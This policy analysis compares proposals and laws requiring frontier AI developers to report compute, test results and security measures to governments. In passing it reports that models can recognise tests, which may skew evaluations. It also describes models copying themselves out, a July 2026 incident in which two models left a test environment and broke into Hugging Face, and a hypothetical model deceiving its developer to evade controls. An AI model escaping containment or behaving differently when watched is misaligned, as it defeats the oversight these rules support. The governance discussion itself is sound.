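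The trade groups asked for better protection for reported information. SIIA pointed to recent breaches of government-held information and called for an isolated system with strict access controls. It particularly objected to email, since anyone who breaks into the inbox can get both an encrypted attachment and the password sent separately. CCIA also wanted a safer channel, and the Center for AI Policy, which supported the rule, suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform.

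The draft allowed for more secure filing than this criticism implies. It required companies to email the quarterly notice but let BIS decide how they should file their answers. BIS could have kept email for the compute facts and set up a secure portal for test results and security measures, though it had not committed to doing so.

The groups were also unsure whether outsiders could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. BIS had said it would treat everything as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information and records that another statute protects, so BIS could probably have refused such requests. But BIS did not mention that act in the rule, and all three groups asked it to settle the matter. A sentence in the final rule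 would have done so, although neither statute would stop hackers from stealing the reports.

MIRI accepted that a leak would be "a large security liability" for data centres, but argued that the sensitivity of the information did not justify less detailed reports. It proposed storing the information in three tiers. The most protected tier would hold technical secrets that could help others build powerful models, and probably the locations of weights and details of cybersecurity measures. The middle tier would hold test results and methods, which officials could share with selected agencies and trusted partners. The lowest tier would hold general information that posed little risk.

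MIRI ranks a description of how a company guards its weights as more dangerous to store than the company's test results. The storage argument is therefore strongest against collecting detailed security measures, and a government could leave those out while still asking for results. Compute facts are safer to hold than either, but a list of the country's largest AI clusters and their locations would still be useful to a saboteur.

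### Checking a short notice

Officials have more ways to check compute facts than test results. Besides the billing records and the two methods of calculation described earlier, they could compare a notice with chip sales. The Future of Life Institute proposed a national registry of large collections of advanced chips, down to the individual processor. Chip makers would report large purchases and their buyers, cloud companies would report the number and type of chips they had, and developers would report the hardware they used for each large run. A company that left a run out of its notices would then have to explain how it had used its chips. Officials have no comparable way to check a company's statement that its model gave little help with a weapon.

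Compute facts also leave less room for argument, provided everyone counts the same way. Computers training a model mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. BIS specified that this step counts as two operations. If a developer counted it as one, the run of 1.02 × 10^26 operations would be recorded as 5.1 × 10^25 and would not have to be reported. CCIA complained that the definition of training was still unclear and asked for a list of activities that did not count. Both CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to follow the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A short set of rules can settle these disagreements, whereas experts may still disagree about a red-team result after months of study.

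Verification has drawbacks, however. The registry would place new duties on chip makers and cloud companies, and would give the government a detailed record of who buys computing power. MIRI wanted cluster owners to report their power use, their sales of old hardware and how much of their capacity they used for training, along with information on customers who stayed below the reporting threshold. Companies would find these duties burdensome even if they never had to report a test result. A government that requires only a short notice and builds none of this still relies largely on the developer's word.

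### What officials would not learn

A government can learn from a compute notice alone that a large model exists or soon will, but not whether it is dangerous. Compute facts would have served mainly the first of the defence reasons BIS had given for the reports, which was to count the companies able to build large models. Officials would have learned nothing from them about whether a model was reliable enough for military equipment, easy for a foreign government to steal, or able to help someone make a weapon.

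Encode Justice cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release, and that after further review the team judged the released model unsafe. Officials could have known about the training run months in advance from a compute notice without learning that the tests were rushed or what the results were. Test results attached to a quarterly report might also have come too late. Encode Justice calculated that BIS could have gone two and a half months without hearing of the incident, and asked that BIS be able to request information in the two weeks before a release.

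## The case for including test results and security measures

In 2025, several AI companies released new models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the year's main developments. Outsiders learned of these doubts because the companies chose to publish them. Supporters of fuller reports argue that a government that wants warning of a dangerous model has to ask the developer what it found in testing.

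### What compute facts leave out

The argument gets stronger as training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. MIRI's *Request for Comments on the Proposed Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. Developers can save even more training compute by letting a model work longer on each answer. In an example from *Beyond Training*, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass takes perhaps only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers.

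MIRI still wanted BIS to keep the compute threshold and revise it regularly, because it knew of no better measure. Even if reports had to include more, the developer of a dangerous model trained with 10^24 operations would not have to file one, so officials would learn nothing about it.

Without required reports, officials have few ways to find out what developers know about models above the threshold. Developers know which safety problems came up in training and how their models did in internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays private. The leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than anything they have released. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, so a confidential report to the government could arrive earlier and include what the public version leaves out. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in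 April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently. Key sections of the risk assessment were still redacted, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026).

Supporters also want the report to cover security measures, which help officials interpret the test results. Suppose a company finds that its model can help make a nerve agent, trains it to refuse, and reports that it now refuses every time. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which usually takes very little compute. The test result therefore holds only as long as the company keeps control of the weights, and an official who knows nothing about the company's security cannot tell how long that is likely to be.

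### Who would receive what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) made the general case that reporting would raise awareness of risks, push developers toward safer practices, and help policymakers decide what to regulate and how. Its ten authors include Hadfield, who had proposed the national registry, and Heim, who called compute a very crude proxy for risk.

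Kolt and colleagues sorted the information into three groups, with different recipients:

- **Development and deployment.** Developers would describe current and upcoming training runs, including compute, data and training methods, and say what people use the models for. Only the government would receive this.
- **Risks and harms.** Developers would report the results of internal and external tests, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and safety incidents, including near misses. The government, other developers and independent experts would receive this.
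- **Mitigations.** Developers would describe their safeguards, security standards and staff screening, including cases where these had failed. The recipients would be the same as for risks and harms.

A compute notice would cover a small part of the first group. The sharing between companies goes beyond anything in Executive Order 14110. Kolt and colleagues reasoned that developers can improve their precautions by learning what went wrong elsewhere, and proposed sharing this information only with developers that contributed some themselves.

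Kolt and colleagues proposed several protections for developers in return for reporting. Trade secrets would go only to the government, and a developer might show evidence of a dangerous capability to some agencies and not others. Reports that rivals could read would omit the developer's name where possible, although the test details might still reveal it. They also suggested a legal safe harbour, which would shield companies from liability arising from their reports. Without one, a company that documents a flaw in its model may be creating evidence that could be used against it in court.

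Kolt and colleagues observed that the executive order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain or what form they should take. BIS's draft rule also left most of this open, and the supporters who commented in October 2024 made many suggestions.

### What supporters asked BIS to collect

The most concrete list came from METR, a research nonprofit that had tested GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous capabilities in partnership with their developers. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) suggested measures that BIS could ask about in each area of concern. These are some of them:

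| Area | Examples of what BIS could request |
|---|---|
| Biology | Scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge; how much better people plan biological weapons tasks with the model's help than without it |
| Cyberattacks | The share of 40 professional-level hacking challenges that the model solves; how well it detects software vulnerabilities |
| Self-replication and AI research | Results on self-replication tasks; scores on machine-learning engineering problems; how much staff expect AI progress to speed up in the next year |
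| Autonomy | How long a task the model can handle, measured on METR's own set of tasks |
| Resistance to misuse | How often people or programs succeed in getting harmful answers |
| Security of model weights | Which measures the company has adopted from each of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND |
| Evading human control | How reliably the developer's methods detect a deceptive model |

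METR also pointed out a wording error in BIS's draft rule, which asked companies to describe what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". On a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety" and wanted the rule to refer to NIST's guidance on testing.

The Future of Life Institute wanted tester profiles along with the raw data so that officials could judge how far to trust a result. Chaudhry (2024) wrote for the institute, in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, that tests by people with little knowledge of weapons could create a false sense of security. The profiles would give each tester's field, years of experience and previous red-teaming work. Chaudhry also wanted each company's first report to summarise its existing safety and security measures,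 and later reports to describe any changes.

Several groups thought quarterly reports would miss sudden discoveries. Chaudhry asked for notice within one week when a model showed dangerous abilities that its developer had not expected. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, wanted notice within five days of any major improvement with imminent consequences for national defence. A compute notice cannot cover such discoveries, because they may come long after the developer has reported the training run.

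Palisade Research wanted companies to estimate when they or their rivals would build models with particular dangerous capabilities. MIRI wanted to know how much companies were using AI to speed up their own research. It also wanted to know whether they could stop in an emergency, including who could order a shutdown, on what grounds, and whether anyone had practised it. It cited a data centre fire in France where cutting the electricity took three hours because the building had no universal switch.

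Some suggestions were meant to make the reports easier to use. Palisade Research proposed a short summary form for readers without technical training. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked BIS to pass safety-critical information to other agencies and develop reporting standards with outside groups. The Center for AI Policy asked BIS to state clearly in the final rule what information it required, a clarification the trade groups would also have welcomed.

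### Three successes in a hundred

The Future of Life Institute worried that an average could hide the few testers who got dangerous help. An average can also hide a model's rare successes. Suppose a developer asks its model 100 times to plan the production of a toxin, and experts grade each answer from 0 to 100. Model A gives 97 useless answers and three complete, correct plans. Model B gets a few trivial steps right and scores 3 every time. Both models average 3, so a summary that reports only the average makes them look equally harmless.

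Nobody could make the toxin with model B's answers, but an attacker using model A can keep asking. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one complete plan after n attempts is 1 − 0.97^n, or about 26% after 10 attempts, 50% after 23 and 95% after 100. The attacker still has to recognise the correct plan, which may be hard for a novice. The raw results could also show that all three successes came from the same unusual wording, in which case anyone who learned that wording might succeed almost every time.

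Rarer failures may not show up in a test of this size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions. The team, mostly from Anthropic, estimated how likely each test query was to draw out dangerous information, then extrapolated from the ten most successful queries to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. An agency would need the results for individual queries to make a forecast like this, because the method depends on the extremes and not the average.

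### Comparing results from different developers

Officials who received test results from 15 companies would often be unable to tell which model was the most dangerous, even if every company had been honest.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the public reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, in which a model has to find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version where the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's designers later gave both models a harder version, where the model has to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. An official who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model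 was no better at virology than the old one.

The choice of comparison matters too. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

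The format of the questions can change a score by itself. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same questions with and without a list of possible answers, and their safety scores differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open ones. The tests also covered milder problems such as bias and flattery. Gringras leaves open whether tests for weapons knowledge are more robust, so readers shouldn't assume that they are.

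Test results also vary with the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and breaks its work into steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) warns that published scores don't separate what a model can do from what its scaffold lets it do. A company that tests with a poor scaffold may honestly report a low score, but a capable attacker can build a better scaffold.

### False reassurance

Developers also choose which tests to run and how much effort to put into them. The ailabwatch newsletter article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies bring out too little of their models' abilities in testing and usually don't explain why their results would show that a model is safe. A company can also test a model only with its safeguards on. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that this makes the model look less dangerous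 than it will be if users later get around the safeguards.

A newer difficulty is that models can often recognise a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models hundreds of transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

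Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test, not whether they behave differently when they spot one. If models do behave differently, test results could be wrong in either direction. A model might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it can tell that a simulation isn't real. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

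Most of these problems weaken reassuring test results more than alarming ones. If testers get a working cyberattack out of a model, the model can produce one, whatever the tests missed. Failing to get one is much weaker evidence that the model cannot. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks.

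Worrying test results also need careful interpretation, because a model with a high score on a biology quiz may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* looked at eight developers and found that they relied most often on publicly described benchmarks. Models had quickly mastered these benchmarks, but the implications for actual risk were uncertain. Reported results are therefore most useful as a reason to look more closely at a model, and are a poor basis for declaring one safe. An official who uses them to declare a model safe could be worse off than one who has only a compute figure and knows how little it shows.

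### Whether the agency could use the reports

Somebody in government has to tell a worrying result from a routine one. Kolt and colleagues wanted any agency that received reports to have tight information security, technical competence, the authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to act impartially. They thought governments would need significant time and talent to build this capacity.

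BIS knew how to survey industries, but judging a virology test takes a different skill, so supporters expected it to get help. MIRI wanted it to share dangerous-capability results with the AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. The Center for AI Policy suggested regular meetings with the Defense Department's AI office and stressed that the reports would achieve little without enough resources and communication between departments.

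The federal government's capacity still looks thin two years later. The Commerce Department's division for assessing new AI models is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raises doubts about the independence Kolt and colleagues wanted. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately.

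There has been some progress on shared tests. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described the benchmark's purpose as helping agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. If officials give every model the same test, they can compare scores without having to account for differences in companies' methods, but running the tests themselves takes more staff than reading reports.

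At most 15 companies would be reporting, so a small team of good specialists could read everything they submit. This makes the shortage of expertise a weaker objection than it seems. But until a government has such a team, it has little use for raw data from thousands of test queries.

### Common formats, outside testers and staff reports

Supporters have answers to the problems of comparison and trust, but each asks more of developers than handing over the results they already have.

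One answer is a common format such as STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, with 28 criteria and a three-page template. Under STREAM, a developer states, among other things, which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were on, how many times it ran the test, how human experts did, and what result would have changed its conclusion. The developer also flags any departure from the test's usual method, which would have alerted readers to the easier virology test in the o3 report. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include a statement from that body.

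STREAM covers the quality of reporting, and McCaslin and colleagues say explicitly that it does not certify the tests themselves. A developer could fill in the template perfectly for a weak test, though a knowledgeable reader would then be more likely to notice the weakness. The format also creates work for developers. Reed and colleagues applied it to the three model reports and found seven criteria that none of the reports met. Some gaps would take only a few more sentences to fill, but a company that had run a test once, with no human comparison, might have to recruit experts and run it again, or explain why a comparison was not feasible.

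Independent testers would address the conflict of interest more directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. Kolt and colleagues had suggested that auditors approved by regulators could help detect misreporting. Both proposals are much more intrusive than requiring a company to send the government a document, because the company would have to let outsiders examine its model, and a serious examination might require a version without safeguards.

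The third answer is to hear from employees. Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS all wanted employees to be able to contact BIS directly, and IAPS would have let third parties do so as well. Chaudhry argued that staff are likely to see a dangerous capability first, and may disagree with how their employer describes it. Palisade Research also wanted BIS to interview employees every quarter, choosing them from a company roster. Companies would also have to confirm that their confidentiality agreements did not penalize anyone for speaking to the bureau.

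A channel for staff to report to officials is probably the least burdensome check on selective reporting, since it requires no new tests. Companies would still have to change contracts and accept that officials may hear things management would have left out. But employees can describe only what someone has looked for. If a company never tests its model for help with biological weapons, its staff may have nothing to add to its official report on that risk.

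Even after reporting accurately, a company is free to decide what to do about the findings. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but warned that reporting was "no guarantee that companies will act responsibly", because commercial pressure could still lead them to release models without enough testing. It thought only required safety measures or clearer legal liability would change those incentives.

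## The case for a short notice first and separate safety duties later

The Center for AI Policy warned that reports cannot make companies act responsibly. If so, a government can require testing and security directly. Some supporters of compute thresholds would do this in two stages. Compute would first determine only which developers and models the government examines. Any duty to test a model, protect its weights or restrict its use would then come from a separate rule, which lawmakers would have to justify publicly.

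### Compute selects, test results decide

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* makes this case most directly. The essay appeared in autumn 2024, soon after California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Newsom had asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. The essay proposed using both, one after the other.

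The essay is about dangers that models did not yet pose but might soon, such as giving an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. The leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so these abilities would probably appear in such models first. A government could set the threshold just above the current generation and have every model above it tested. It would restrict only the models found to be dangerous, and if a whole generation proved harmless, it could raise the threshold.

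Much of the argument is about cost. Suppose developers release 1,000 new models in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Testing all of them would cost $500 million, and testing only the ten trained with the most compute would cost $5 million. The cheaper scheme would miss any dangerous model among the other 990. Transformer accepts that risk because universal testing would ruin many start-ups and mostly examine models that nobody had reason to fear. Selecting models by number of users instead of compute would not solve the problem, since a model has no users until its developer releases it.

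Heim and Koessler think a compute threshold should be used to alert regulators to models that could cause large-scale harm and to make companies spend enough on understanding those risks. They think measured capabilities should mainly determine what a company must then do to reduce the risks. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The user count triggers this assessment but doesn't determine what, if anything, a platform has to change.

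They make an exception for precautions. A developer might have to guard a large training run closely before anyone knows what the model can do, and could relax security later if the model proved safe enough. The exception makes sense because someone could steal the weights before testing is finished.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a proposal that relied far more heavily on compute, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The act would have had several tiers. Developers of lower-compute models would have had to register them in advance and run benchmarks, and developers of models above a higher threshold would have needed a permit before training or releasing them. Because compute determined who needed permission, even a harmless model would have required a permit if it was large enough.

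The BIS draft rule also had two steps, an emailed notice and then a set of questions, but both were part of one reporting duty. No separate rule required the tests that BIS would have asked about. In a two-stage law, legislators would have to write that rule, choose an agency to enforce it and decide what happens to a developer that refuses to comply.

### Whether compute should choose the developers

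Even a light first stage fails if it covers the wrong models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should cover large AI companies instead of models above a compute threshold. Their main example is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but almost certainly used too little training compute for SB 1047 to have covered it.

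They also expect endless disputes over what counts as training. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint. A model above the threshold might discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. Lawmakers could write a rule for each case, but states might write different rules, and companies could adjust their accounting to stay just under the threshold.

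Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a set amount. The law would have covered OpenAI, and therefore o1-mini, because of the company's size. Transformer had suggested counting other kinds of compute or including models as capable as those above the threshold, a looser fix that it admitted was "a bit of a fudge".

However, a spending test can miss newcomers. At the price Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $210 million in chip rental. A start-up could pay for that and still spend less than $1 billion a year. And while officials can tell from a company's accounts that it is large enough to regulate, they can't tell that it is about to start a large training run. A law could apply its safety duties to large companies and still require a compute notice from anyone planning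 a large run.

### The EU's notice and its safety duties

The EU's AI Act puts the notice and the safety duties in separate articles, although the same threshold of 10^25 operations triggers both. The Act presumes that a model above that threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general models.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, an online version of the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold or they learn that it will. Developers can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, according to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The notice needs only to show that the model meets the condition and does not have to include test results.

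A developer may attach arguments to its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Heim and Koessler hoped that developers could use test results in this way to free harmless models from further duties. But the arguments have to come with the notice, and a developer that files before training has no finished model to test. Article 52 lets developers request a reassessment after six months, but only for models that the Commission designated under its separate power.

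Under the safety duties in Article 55, developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines it runs on. These duties follow from the model's classification, so a developer cannot avoid them by not reporting the model. If the Commission learns of an unreported model, it can make the designation itself.

The Act goes further than a pure two-stage scheme, because crossing a compute threshold brings a duty to reduce risks as well as to look for them. Heim and Koessler thought this acceptable if the detailed rules based the required precautions on evaluation results.

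Most of those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show how they comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance another way.

Under the Code, evaluators should have enough computing power and staff, and the recommended minimum is 20 business days with the model before release. Where security allows, they should also get a version with few or no safeguards. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed. At a minimum, signatories must protect their models from outside attackers who do not work for a state and from insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out.

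Signatories send the results to the Commission's AI Office in a model report, along with a framework describing their general approach to safety. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists these documents separately from the Article 52 notice and from incident reports, though all go through the same confidential filing system.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but left the notice in place. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission may now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or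 €15 million. The Commission began with requests for information. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk.

### State laws without a notice

California's SB 53, which succeeded the vetoed SB 1047 and took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties but apparently requires no compute notice. Kodama and Chen's guide covers the law's main filings, none of which is notice of a training run. The law uses compute only to define who is covered, which is any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

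A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with outside parties and secures its model weights. It can choose much of the content, but it must follow what it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Every three months, unless it arranges another schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

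New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, except that it requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports, so New York probably doesn't require a notice either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that both laws apply only to developers. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. Without those duties, a state that suspected an unreported run would have no regular reports from cloud companies to compare with the developer's account.

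| Law | Who is covered | What the developer files or publishes | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | A compute estimate and the method behind it | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the model will | The Commission, which publishes a list of the models |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The same developers | Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | The AI Office |
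| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | A safety framework and a model report | Model report before release | The AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Developers at 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | A safety framework and release reports | Framework kept in force; report at each release | The public |
| California SB 53 | The same developers | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Usually 15 days for incidents; every three months for summaries | Mainly the Office of Emergency Services |
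| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | A more detailed framework; incident reports | 72 hours for incidents | The public for the framework, the state for incidents |

### One developer under three laws

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations in 2027, when all three laws will apply. It has signed the EU Code and intends to sell the model in Europe. On 1 February it commits 100,000 H100 chips to the run, so it knows the model will cross the EU threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 February.

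Training starts on 1 March. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, the run passes 10^25 operations after about three days and 10^26 after 29 days, and finishes in late May. SB 53 covers the company from the first day of training at the latest, but the company does not have to tell California that the run has begun. If this is its first model of this size, officials might not learn that the law applies until the company publishes its safety framework.

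In June, the company's engineers start using the model internally. If the company assesses whether this use could lead to a catastrophe, it sends California a summary within about three months. For a release on 1 September, outside evaluators should have access by early August to get their 20 business days. The company must send its model report to the AI Office before the release and publish a report for California by the release date.

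The laws differ more when something goes wrong. If a hacker copies the weights in July, the company has five days to inform the AI Office under the Code. California requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If the model instead deceives its developer and gets around the developer's controls outside a test, California requires a report within 15 days, and New York's deadline for reportable incidents is 72 hours. The Code's deadlines depend on the resulting harm, so the same incident might not trigger one.

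The penalties also differ. An EU fine for this company could reach 3% of turnover, or about $60 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

A start-up with no revenue that carried out the same run would have the same duties under the EU Act. In California it would have to report critical incidents, but not publish a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. California would therefore learn much less about a model that may be just as dangerous.

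### Anthropic's proposal

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its own plan for a law, the *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would not cover the start-up in the example unless the start-up's spending passed $1 billion. Like the state laws, the plan uses compute to define who is covered and does not require developers to give notice of a training run.

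Developers would have to test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, lead to a loss of control, or automate research that could make the other dangers worse. They would publish their findings whenever they released a substantially more capable model, and would publish a general risk report at least every six months.

Each developer would also have to start using an independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, have access to the developer's most capable models, and publish a review stating any disagreement with the company's conclusions. To stop companies from hiring the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign them at random.

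Anthropic is less definite about what should happen when an evaluator finds a serious danger. It wants the government to have some way to block or deter dangerous releases. For example, an agency might fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. One optional safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any of these measures, though in an emergency it could impose temporary limits that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Another would let the agency act only if the company's assessment or the outside evaluator, rather than the agency itself, found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the company had skipped a required step.

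This is close to the scheme Transformer described, but it adds the company's finances to the first filter and has outsiders check the tests. Because the law would spell out the duty to test and the grounds for a ban, a developer could challenge either one directly. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It has already published a risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview, so some of these duties would be less of a burden for it than for a rival that publishes little.

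### Whether the second stage would follow

A legislature that passes the notice first may never pass the safety duties. Officials would then receive compute facts year after year without any power to act on them, and supporters of safety rules would have used their best opportunity to pass only a notice.

Two Senate bills give some reason for this fear, though neither has become law. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory government testing for developers above a compute threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that release would have depended on compliance. The other bill, S.5061, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

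The House has considered broader plans that would also affect the states. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July, some of the same members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so it would close the gap in California's rule.

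Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, just as the RAISE Act takes effect. Anthropic opposes federal pre-emption of state rules unless Congress enacts rules at least as strong as the toughest in Anthropic's own plan. Even then, it would accept pre-emption only on the specific subjects Congress had chosen to regulate.

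Lawmakers can pass separate notice and safety duties together, as the EU did in one law. California and New York enacted safety duties but seem to have left out the notice, even though it is less burdensome, perhaps because few people push for a requirement to report on chips. The fear that safety duties will never follow the notice assumes that lawmakers pass the notice first, which differs from what happened in the EU and apparently in both states.

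### What separation gains and loses

The main advantage of separate duties is clear authority. When the AI Office asks a developer how it evaluated a model, it can rely on an article that requires evaluation. BIS, by contrast, would have had to explain how a test result on biological weapons served a study of the defence industry. Courts can also judge each duty separately, so if a court struck down a duty to test, officials could still receive compute notices, provided the law allowed the other duties to stand.

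Separate duties can also have separate thresholds, an advantage the EU gave up by using one threshold for both. Many models now passing 10^25 operations will be far from the most capable. If the Commission raises the threshold to spare their developers the cost of evaluations, it will also stop receiving notices about those models. Setting a lower threshold for the notice than for testing would keep officials informed at little cost.

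Filing twice is a minor drawback because the first filing is so short. Delay is a more serious one. For a year, developers in the EU had safety duties that the Commission could not enforce. Leading companies release several models in that time, and a government that learns of a dangerous one in the first stage may be unable to stop its release.

A notice can still be useful before the second stage is complete, because officials learn whom to question, but it will not alert them to an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. By November the Commission was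 asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and evaluation results, because the strictest duties still depend on what companies report about themselves. Splitting the duties between two articles does not change that dependence.

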